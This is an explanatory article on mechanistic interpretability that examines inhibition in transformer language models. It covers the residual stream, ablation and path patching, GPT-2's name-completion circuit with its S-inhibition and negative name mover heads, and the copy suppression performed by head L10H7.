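# Copy suppression, negative heads and self-repair: ordinary inhibition in transformer language models

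## How a transformer makes a prediction, and what counts as inhibition

Inhibition in a neural network means that activity in one component lowers the activity of another component or the score of an output. It is common in transformer language models, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has parts that lower the score of the word the model is about to produce. Subtraction is a routine operation in any computer, but similar behaviour in a person might suggest mixed motives. The question is whether one part of a model counteracting another is a sign of clashing motives or just ordinary computation.

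Motives conflict, in the sense used here, when two states steer behaviour toward different ends. To tell whether this is happening inside a model, we need to know what its parts are and how one part can suppress another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field by requiring that a study engage with the model's internals as well as its inputs and outputs, and that it intervene on those internals so that its claims are about causes.

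### Logits and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. For a given stretch of text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Because every token shares that sum, changing one logit changes every probability.

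A transformer computes its logits from a running vector. At each token position the model keeps a list of numbers, from a few hundred in a small model up to tens of thousands in a large one. The list starts as a code for the token at that position, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and bases its analysis of small transformers on the fact that the stream is a plain sum. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and the products are the logits.

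The stream is a sum, so no layer can overwrite anything. What one layer adds stays there until another layer adds its negative. The stream is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space by reading a direction and writing its opposite, which they describe as memory management. The evidence was only suggestive (some neurons had input and output weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions). But because the stream is a sum in any transformer, a model needs negative terms for every correction and to clear space, which bears directly on the question of motives.

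MLP layers and attention layers both add to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes the result through a function that turns negative values into roughly zero. The neuron then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of attention heads that run in parallel. Researchers label each head by its layer and number, so L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10.

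An attention head has two parts that are useful to study separately. The QK (query and key) part determines how much the head attends to each position. It compares the stream at the current position with the stream at that position and every earlier one, giving each a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The OV (output and value) part determines what the head writes. It multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix, and the head adds the results, weighted by attention, to the stream at the current position.

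In many heads, the OV part raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a single-layer model in which 10 of the 12 heads did a significant amount of this copying. Flipping the sign of the OV matrix while leaving the QK part unchanged would make the same head lower that logit. GPT-2 has heads much like this, including the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name in a name-completion task.

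### A prediction as a sum

Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, each logit is very nearly a sum too, with one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum for a whole transformer in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, but three components are enough to show the idea. Suppose a model has to continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" and its vocabulary holds only three cities. The numbers in this example are invented.

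| | Paris | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attention head | +4.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Middle MLP layer | +2.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Late attention head | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit (the sum) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |

A component's direct effect is the amount its output adds to or subtracts from a logit, with everything else held fixed. The late head has a direct effect of −1.5 on Paris. Without that head, the logit would be 6.0 and the probability 96%. The model answers Paris either way, but with less confidence when the head is present, so a correct prediction can include a negative contribution.

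Normalisation makes the sum slightly inexact. Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a number proportional to its overall size, which depends on all the components at once. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out how this affects the logits when a component is removed. Suppose a token has a logit of 10, of which one head supplies 0.3. Removing the head should lower the logit to 9.7. But if the removal also shrinks the stream, so that everything left in it counts 5% more, the logit rises to about 10.2. This happened in Pythia-160M, a small open model, where replacing the output of one last-layer head with zeros could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been adding to it. Analysts therefore usually hold the normalising number fixed when they compute direct effects, so that the terms add up properly.

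Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Paris's logit is 2.0 higher than London's, so Paris is e², or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the absolute values are. A head that subtracts 1.5 from Paris's logit therefore produces exactly the same probabilities as a head that adds 1.5 to both London's and Rome's, though the first looks like suppression and the second like help for the rivals.

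Researchers deal with this by fixing a baseline. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) centres the logits, as do Rushing and Nanda, by subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary so that the mean is zero. In the three-city example, centring changes the late head's effect substantially, to −1.0 on Paris and +0.5 on each of the others. Centring makes little difference in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, because lowering one token's logit by 1.5 moves the average by only about 0.00003, so "this head lowers one token" is the natural description.

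The baseline can also be a single rival token, and this can change the result. A component that adds 1 to the logit for Paris and 2 to the logit for London raises Paris relative to the vocabulary as a whole but lowers it relative to London. A claim that a head is negative is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline.

### Taking a component out

Researchers can calculate a component's direct effect without changing the model's computation. To test whether the model depends on the component, they ablate it, which means replacing its output with something else and running the later layers. The total effect is the resulting change in the logit, including the effect of any changes in later components' outputs.

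The two measures can disagree. Suppose the late head in the Paris example subtracts, rather than a fixed 1.5, a quarter of the score that earlier components have given Paris, which was 6.0. Ablating the early head removes its 4.0, which would lower the logit from 4.5 to 0.5 if nothing else changed. But the remaining earlier components give Paris only 2.0, so the late head subtracts 0.5 instead of 1.5, and the logit is 1.5. Ablation therefore lowers the logit by only 3.0, which underestimates the early head's direct effect of 4.0 by a quarter.

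The total effect can also be much larger than the direct effect. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the total effects were large but the direct effects were close to zero, because early layers mostly produce information that later layers use.

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from this method when they traced GPT-2's name-completion circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference texts. This removes whatever varies across those texts and keeps whatever they have in common, so the choice of texts determines what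 the experiment tests. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on some other input. Each replacement is then a vector that the component actually produces, but a single one can mislead. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts and saw substantial variation between them.

### Reading and steering the middle layers

The logit lens estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied GPT-2's unembedding matrix, normally used only after the final layer, to the residual stream after each intermediate layer. The resulting predictions mostly made sense. Given text that broke off at "GPT-3, an aut", the model's top guess at one stage was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". The model often had a decent guess by the middle layers, but in one passage that repeated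 a phrase about the word "plasma", it predicted the second "plasma" only in the last few layers.

Applying the same operation to a single component's output, instead of the whole stream, gives that component's direct effect. The lens helps researchers spot suppression. If a token's score rises through most of the layers and dips near the end, some late component is probably lowering it. But the original post calls the lens a partial view, and Ferrando and colleagues note that its readings are implausible in some models, which has led researchers to train a separate translation for the intermediate layers.

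Heads and layers are coarse units of analysis, and single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that respond to a recognisable concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns a long dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and activity in the dictionary, which keeps the number of active features low. The rebuilt vector always loses some information, and Ferrando and colleagues cite one study in which it missed between 1 and 15% of the variance.

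Once experimenters have found a direction, they can add it to the stream or subtract it while the model runs, which is called steering. For example, subtracting a multiple of a sentiment direction is enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour by intervention supports a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism that normally produces it. This warning applies to inhibition because an experimenter can inhibit a feature even if nothing inside the model ever does.

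### Four kinds of inhibition

The phrase "one part pushes against another" can describe four different events in a transformer. The most direct is suppression, in which a component lowers the logit of a particular token. In copy suppression, for example, an attention head lowers the logit of a token that has appeared in the context and that earlier layers already predict.

Suppression can arise in a very small network. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with no MLP layers and a vocabulary of eight tokens on a single task. The input contained two names, one of them twice, and the network had to produce the name that occurred once. With one attention head, it gave each name a probability of about one half, but with two heads it was right every time. The first head wrote roughly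 the correct name plus the wrong one, and the second wrote the correct name minus the wrong one. When the two outputs are added, the wrong name cancels and the correct one counts double.

The two heads' roles were not fully separate, because part of the second head's output favoured the correct name. Still, one of the heads suppresses a candidate answer in a network trained on only 60 different sequences for a single task, where it is hard to say what a competing aim would be. An experiment with six names in a fixed template cannot settle how suppression arises in a large model, but it does show that suppression alone does not imply competing aims.

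A component can also reduce another head's attention to a position. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found heads that make name-copying heads attend less to a repeated name. Because attention weights add up to one, the other positions gain whatever weight that position loses. If two names have equal attention scores, each gets half the weight, and lowering one score by 2 changes the split to 88 to 12. The copying head then writes mostly the other name. The inhibition therefore boosts the right answer, and the inhibiting head need not have lowered any logit itself.

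Turning a feature off is more abrupt than lowering a logit, because of the flattening function in MLP layers. Suppose one direction in the stream contributes +2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −5. The neuron's output is about zero, so it writes almost nothing to the stream, and changing the −5 to −10 has almost no further effect. In one known case, features for familiar names turn off features for a default "can't answer" response.

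Finally, a component can raise a token's logit by suppressing it less. After the ablation in the Paris example, the late head subtracted 0.5 instead of 1.5, so the logit ended up one point higher than it otherwise would have. McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real model, where late MLP layers that normally lowered the top token's logit lowered it less after an ablation removed an attention layer's support for that token. Someone who sees only the recovery could easily mistake it for a backup component adding new support. Comparing the later component's direct effect before and after the ablation distinguishes the two cases. If the effect was negative and moved toward zero, the token has been released from inhibition rather than newly promoted.

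## Heads that write against the right answer in a name-completion task

GPT-2 small can complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Four of those heads inhibit other heads, and the model fails the task without them. Two others, the negative name movers, lower the logit of "Mary".

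The task is indirect object identification, which Adhikari's one-layer network also learned. The right answer is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random first names, places and objects. They used both orders of the two names, so the answer could not be determined from order alone.

The main measure was the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and at that value the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its probability averaged only 49%, because other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only the two names, so a head can increase it either by raising the logit for "Mary" or by lowering the logit for "John".

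### Path patching

Ablating a head does not show which later heads passed the change on. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to solve this problem. It alters what one head sends to one destination and leaves the other routes alone:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record every head's output.
2. Do the same for a prompt from the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.
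3. Run the original prompt again, but take one head's output from the three-name prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, and record what the destination would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with that altered value at the destination, and let everything after it respond.

The change in the logit difference shows how much the answer depends on that one connection. The destination can be the final logits or one input of a later head, such as its query. When the destination is the logits, path patching measures nearly the same thing as the direct effect, with a difference because the outputs of MLP layers along the way can still change.

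Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backward from the logits, at each step looking for the heads that fed into the ones they had already found. The circuit is easier to follow in the order the model computes it.

### From the repeated name to the answer

The circuit solves the task in roughly the way a person could, by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice and giving the one left over.

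Heads in the early layers detect the repeated name. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads such as L3H0 attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads such as L5H5 get the same information indirectly. They normally continue repeated patterns, so if B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B after the next A. To do this, they attend to the word after the first "John", and the name-completion circuit uses that location.

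The four S-inhibition (subject-inhibition) heads, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, come next. They act at the last word of the prompt, "to", where they put an average of 51% of their attention on the second "John". Their output changes the queries of later heads called name movers, which then attend less to "John".

The name movers (L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0) attend to names and copy them to the output. The S-inhibition heads steer them away from "John", so on average 59% of their attention goes to "Mary". To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through each head's OV matrix. The input name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

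The S-inhibition heads could be marking "John" by the name itself or by its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues built prompts that changed one signal without the other, and copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those prompts into the original run. The logit differences were:

| Name signal | Correct position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
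| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The position signal has the larger effect. The formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name approximates the logit difference in all six results, with an average error of 7% of the normal difference. Each variable is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for a reversed one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. Reversing both signals makes the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

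In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into 64 parts, each of which writes along a single direction in the residual stream. They found that one or two parts carried most of the position signal to the mover head L9H9. They then replaced L8H10's whole output with a multiple of one such direction. Scaling it one way made L9H9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which was correct. So one number can control which name L9H9 avoids. That number works as a pointer to a place in the text, and nothing about it suggests a separate goal.

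### Two heads that lower the right answer

When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from each head to the logits, replacing the output of L10H7 or L11H10 greatly increased the logit difference. These two heads, the negative name movers, therefore write against the correct name.

These two heads attend to names as the name movers do, but they worsen the logit difference by lowering the logit of the name they attend to rather than by promoting "John". Wang and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the copying test with the sign of the OV matrix flipped, so that the tokens a head lowers most rank highest. The name appeared among the top five tokens in 98% of samples, against 12% for an average head.

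The negative heads attend mainly to "Mary" because earlier heads have already promoted it. When McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, replaced the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with one from unrelated names, both negative heads attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John". The S-inhibition signal that steers the name movers toward "Mary" also helps steer one negative head, L11H10, toward it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks the model's weight matrices into small components and traces this signal from the S-inhibition head L8H6 to L11H10's attention.

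Wang and colleagues measured how both kinds of inhibition affect the task in the isolated circuit, with the heads outside it mean-ablated. The circuit's logit difference was about 3.1. Removing all four S-inhibition heads cut it to 0.24, leaving almost no preference between the names. Removing both negative name movers raised it to 4.07. Removing only one of them had much less effect (3.13 without L11H10 and 3.27 without L10H7), so each seems to compensate partly for the loss of the other.

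S-inhibition is therefore a step in finding the answer. The negative name movers are better candidates for a conflict within the circuit, because they lower the logit of the correct answer that the rest of the circuit has produced.

Wang and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation, which they labelled speculation: the negative heads might help the model hedge. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so confident mistakes incur large penalties. If a model gives one name a probability of 99% and the other 1%, its penalty is 0.01 when the likelier name is right and 4.6 when it is wrong. Lowering the 99% to 90% changes those penalties to 0.11 and 2.3, which reduces the average penalty if the likelier name is wrong more than about 4% of the time. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on fewer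 than 1% of these prompts, so any benefit from hedging probably comes from other text.

The negative name movers' effect is not limited to people's names or to sentences about who gave something to whom. Wang and colleagues also gave the model sequences of random tokens that repeated halfway through, where the correct next token is the one that came next in the first half. The heads lowered the correct token's score there too.

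### How complete is the circuit?

To test the 26-head circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every other head and kept the MLP layers running. The circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit, without the negative name movers or the backup name movers (heads that copy the right name mainly when the usual name movers are missing), had a gap of only 0.1. The two omissions probably cancelled, since leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference and leaving out the backups lowers it. A circuit can therefore score well overall even when it lacks the heads that suppress the answer.

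The stricter completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and checks that performance drops equally in both. The simpler circuit failed when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. Without the three name movers, the full model lost only 5% of its logit difference because backup heads took over, but the simpler circuit had no backups. The 26-head circuit passed these tests but failed when an automated search looked for the sets of heads whose removal produced the largest gap between circuit and model. One set produced a gap of 3.09. The simpler circuit did about as badly on that search.

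Variengien, one of the original researchers, later applied an even stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces everything a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from other prompts. When he preserved only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads, the logit difference was 0.83, 22% of the original, and it varied greatly between prompts. He still considered the circuit one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but concluded that many more paths matter.

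Such scores also depend on the method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, and they found that choices like this one greatly change the circuit's measured quality. Automated searches can also easily underestimate inhibition that several heads share if they score each part of the circuit separately. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), a fast method that scores connections individually missed some S-inhibition heads when it had to keep the circuit small, because each head's own score was low. A combined method recovered all four S-inhibition heads.

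### A larger model and a second task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same kind of circuit in GPT-2 medium, but its negative mover head, L19H1, attends to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers that name's logit. By their path-patching measure, it was the most important head for getting the answer right. A head that lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to can therefore help or hurt, depending on where it attends.

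Merullo and colleagues then gave GPT-2 medium a task about coloured objects. After one worked example, the prompt lists three objects with their colours (say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter) and asks for the colour of one. The model always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the most important 2% of heads in each task, 25 of 32 (78%) appeared in both, including many of the mover heads.

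The inhibitory heads were not among those 25. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover were important only in the name task. The colour task had three important heads of its own, which direct the movers toward the right item. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one, and replacing their output slightly improved the logit difference.

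Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone gave 81.5%, and on the negative mover alone 78.1%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name-completion circuit.

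This is good evidence that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works for colours as well as names. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 medium uses the connection for both, because the experimenters had to supply the information about which colours were wrong.

### Changed prompts and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit simply discards repeated names by making both names repeat. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives Mary something. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Repeating the right name clearly matters, but the model still got most prompts right when both names repeated, which discarding repeated names cannot explain.

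*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani et al., 2024) reports that GPT-2 small reuses the same 26 heads on prompts of this kind, but that the S-inhibition head L8H6 divides its attention between the repeated names. It also reports that the isolated circuit's success on these prompts is partly an artefact of the ablation. The circuit includes duplicate detection only at the second mention of the subject, so ablating everything else removes the evidence that "Mary" repeats too. These findings support the identified set of heads more than they support the three-step algorithm.

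*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether the published circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's mistakes. The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of its errors. On the remaining errors, the circuit gave the right name.

When Zhang and colleagues restored some of the omitted head outputs, the share of errors reproduced on a new set of prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, a gain of 137 errors. They then went back to the published circuit and changed only the S-inhibition signal that reaches the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, which reproduced 120 of the 137. The errors often depended on the object in the sentence. Replacing the information from the original object, such as "bone", with that from "snack" restored the right answer in 107 cases.

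The negative name movers also contributed to some errors. Changing the representation of the right name that the movers read reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, some of which were among the same 120. The change made the ordinary movers retrieve the right name less and the negative movers retrieve it more, and both effects favoured the wrong name. These results strengthen the case that S-inhibition controls the choice of name, but they also show that the original account left out much of what controls S-inhibition.

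### The same task in other models

The exact heads vary even between nearly identical models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. The study looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when copied from another prompt, reliably made the model give that prompt's answer. GPT-2 small needed three, and each of the other models needed two.

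Inhibition of the repeated name seems more widespread than any particular set of heads, though the evidence is uneven. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters, ablating five heads in each that attended strongly to the repeated name. Accuracy fell by 33 percentage points in Pythia 1B and 32 in OLMo 1B. In OLMoE it hardly changed, but the logit difference dropped from 3.95 to 0.95. Because Xu chose the heads by where they attended, we can't tell whether they redirect the name movers or lower the name's logit themselves. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, far below the figures from Wang et al. and He et al., so these results deserve less weight.

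Changes during training may help explain why models develop this inhibition. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, examined Pythia models saved throughout training and found an early period in which they tended to predict the repeated name instead of the correct one. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia 160M was right only 32% of the time, worse than chance, even though its general text prediction was improving. The same dip appeared in nine other training runs of that model.

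Dahiya and Blondin found a set of heads that copied the repeated name, and replacing those heads' outputs with an average improved the logit difference in all four models they tested. The head that would later do most to lower the repeated name's logit was barely involved at that stage, and gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. Putting that head's fully trained parameters into the early models recovered between 35% and 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. Training to predict the next token first produced copying that was too strong for this task, and later produced suppression that corrected much of the error.

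## Copy suppression step by step in one GPT-2 head

The name-completion task uses only one kind of sentence, so it can't show what L10H7 does in other text. McDougall and colleagues studied the head on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and found that its main role is copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, such as "Mary" in the name task, the head lowers that token's logit.

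### From "love" to "war"

McDougall and colleagues illustrate the process with the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". There are three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a copy. Before L10H7 acts, the residual stream at "and" already favours "love" as the next token, which the logit lens makes visible.
2. L10H7 attends to the original. The head computes its query from that stream, and the query matches the key at the earlier "love".
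3. L10H7 lowers the copy's logit. The OV part turns the vector it reads at "love" into one that points away from the unembedding direction of "love", and the head adds the result to the stream at "and".

None of these steps promotes "war". Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the head the model would give "love" a probability of 50%, "war" 30% and all other tokens together 20%. Lowering the logit of "love" by 1 changes these to 27%, 44% and 29%. "War" becomes the top answer because the softmax redistributes the probability "love" loses. When the researchers ablated L10H7, GPT-2 small completed the phrase as "love and love".

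Similar cases occur in ordinary web text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predict "Adobe" again, but the next word is "passwords". Another page mentions a tourist area in Beijing and continues "A university in". The earlier layers predict "Beijing" again, but the next word is "Northeastern". In both cases L10H7 lowers the logit of the repeated word, which makes the correct word more probable.

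To find out how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head and looked for the predictions that suffered most. They measured this by the loss, the training penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. The 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect accounted for half of its total benefit. The researchers sampled from that 5% and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

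- Just before L10H7, one of the model's ten likeliest next tokens was a token that had already appeared in the text.
- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sampled cases met all three. The sample came from the places where the head helps most, so this percentage doesn't apply to text in general.

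### What the head writes

McDougall and colleagues ablated L10H7's direct effect on the logits separately from its indirect effects through later components. GPT-2 small's average loss on OpenWebText, about 3.03, rose by 0.0102 without the direct effect and by 0.0016 without the indirect effects. Both increases are small, as one might expect for one head out of 144, but the direct effect accounts for most of the head's usefulness.

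The researchers then analysed the head's weights, which let them check every token in the vocabulary without choosing any example text. They needed a vector to represent each token as L10H7 would read it. For this they passed the token's embedding, the vector that starts off the residual stream, through the first MLP layer and used the output, which they call the effective embedding. They chose this because GPT-2 small's performance hardly depends on the original embedding after that layer. Subtracting it from the stream at that point even reduced the average loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044 over 3,000 documents.

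The calculation for the OV part is a product of matrices:

W_U × W_OV × MLP₀(W_E)

From right to left, the terms are W_E, which contains the embeddings of all 50,257 tokens; MLP₀, the first MLP layer; W_OV, which determines what L10H7 writes; and W_U, the unembedding. Their product is a square table with one row and one column per token. The column for "love" lists what the head would add to every token's logit if it attended only to "love", ignoring the scaling from normalisation. The diagonal entry in that column is the effect on the logit for "love" itself.

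If L10H7 suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was one of the ten most negative in its column, compared with 0.02% expected by chance. For 98.86%, it was in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions were function words, such as "of", "the" and "their".

The vectors in a running model may differ from the idealised ones used in the weight analysis, so McDougall and colleagues also checked real text. They collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText where L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on an earlier token. In 78.24% of the pairs, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most, close to the 84.70% from the weight analysis.

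The head often lowers another form of the attended word more than the attended token itself. In 42% of pairs, the attended token was among the ten most lowered tokens but wasn't the most lowered. In 90% of those cases, the most lowered token was closely related to it: a plural or singular, a capitalised form, a word with the same root, or the same letters with a space in front. For example, one recipe begins "Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully". The earlier layers predict "wrapping", but the correct word is "sealing". L10H7 attends to "Wrap" and lowers "wrapping".

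Related words have similar vectors, so some of this overlap would happen anyway. But the average cosine similarity between the attended token and the related token the head suppressed most was only 0.52 (1 means the same direction), which the researchers judged too low to explain the whole effect. They suggest "semantic copy suppression" as a better description, since the head suppresses families of word forms rather than exact tokens.

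### What the head attends to

The OV analysis shows what happens once L10H7 attends to a token. Copy suppression also requires the head to attend to the token that the model is currently predicting. Most heads that lower the logit for "love" when they attend to that word would be useless for correcting copies if they attended to it at random.

McDougall and colleagues tested this with a second product of matrices:

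W_U × W_QK × MLP₀(W_E)

W_QK determines L10H7's attention scores. In the matrix of these scores, each row uses one token's unembedding vector as the query, which represents a residual stream containing only the prediction of that token. Each column uses one token's effective embedding as the key, which represents that token's presence earlier in the text. The row for "love" gives the head's attention score for every possible earlier token when the model predicts "love". In 95.72% of rows, the highest score was on the diagonal, where the predicted token and the earlier token are the same.

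A simpler explanation is that a head that merely matched similar vectors might produce the same diagonal. GPT-2 small embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, so its vector for predicting "love" is closely related to its vector for reading "love". The duplicate-token heads in the name-completion circuit work in roughly this way, attending to earlier copies of the current token. At the end of "All's fair in love and", such a head would attend to an earlier "and", whereas copy suppression requires attention to "love".

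The control therefore replaces the query. Instead of a vector for a predicted token, it uses the effective embedding, which represents a token that is actually present at the current position. If L10H7 only matched similar vectors, this should work at least as well. The 2024 workshop version of *Copy Suppression* gives the median rank of the diagonal entry in its row, where 1 is the highest attention score:

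| Query | L10H7 | L3H0 (a duplicate-token head) |
|---|---|---|
| Token the model predicts | 1 | 1,937 |
| Token at the current position | 79 | 2 |

L3H0 finds earlier copies of the current token but is poor at finding copies of the predicted one, whereas L10H7 is best at finding the predicted token. A median rank of 79 out of 50,257 is still very high, so L10H7's weights do contain some matching of similar vectors, but matching alone can't explain why L10H7 finds the predicted token so much better. The name movers are poor at finding either token, with a best median rank of 561 over all the combinations of vectors that the researchers tried.

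*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small network in which one head copies tokens and another attends to the same tokens and lowers their logits. The second head has no access to the first head's output, so it can't be reacting to the first head's prediction. It seems to slightly adjust the copying head. Opposite outputs from two heads are therefore not enough to show copy suppression of the kind found in GPT-2. That also requires evidence for the attention step, in which the suppressing head reads what earlier layers have predicted.

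### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

The weight analysis covers the whole vocabulary, but it treats each token in isolation. To measure how much of L10H7's behaviour in running text is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything else. The head's output is an attention-weighted sum of vectors from the positions it reads, and their copy-suppression-preserving ablation edits that sum:

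1. At the current position, use the logit lens to find how strongly the model predicts each token that has appeared in the text so far.
2. Keep the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly. Replace the rest with their averages. This is the QK restriction.
3. Reduce each remaining vector to its component along the unembedding direction of the token it came from, and keep that component only if it is negative. This is the OV restriction.
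4. Add the results, use the sum in place of the head's direct contribution to the logits, and compute the new probabilities.

At "and" in "All's fair in love and", the ablation keeps only the part of the vector from "love" that lowers the logit for "love". It would remove anything else L10H7 did at that position, such as promoting "war" or suppressing "peace".

The researchers compared the resulting predictions with the original model's by using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives token i a probability of pᵢ and the altered model gives it qᵢ, then:

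KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The score for the ablation is:

1 − (average KL with only copy suppression kept) / (average KL with the head mean-ablated)

A score of 100% would mean that keeping only the head's copy suppression reproduces the model's predictions exactly, and 0% would mean that keeping it is no better than removing the head's direct effect.

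The invented numbers for "love" and "war" can illustrate how the score is calculated. The original model gives "love", "war" and everything else probabilities of 27%, 44% and 29%. Without the head, the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.110. If the restricted head produces 35%, 39% and 26%, the KL divergence from the original is 0.0147, so the score is 1 − 0.0147/0.110, or 87%.

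The real scores, averaged over OpenWebText, were:

| Restriction | Score |
|---|---|
| Both QK and OV | 76.9% |
| OV only | 81.1% |
| QK only | 95.2% |
| Both, in the 1% of predictions where the head matters most | 88.1% |

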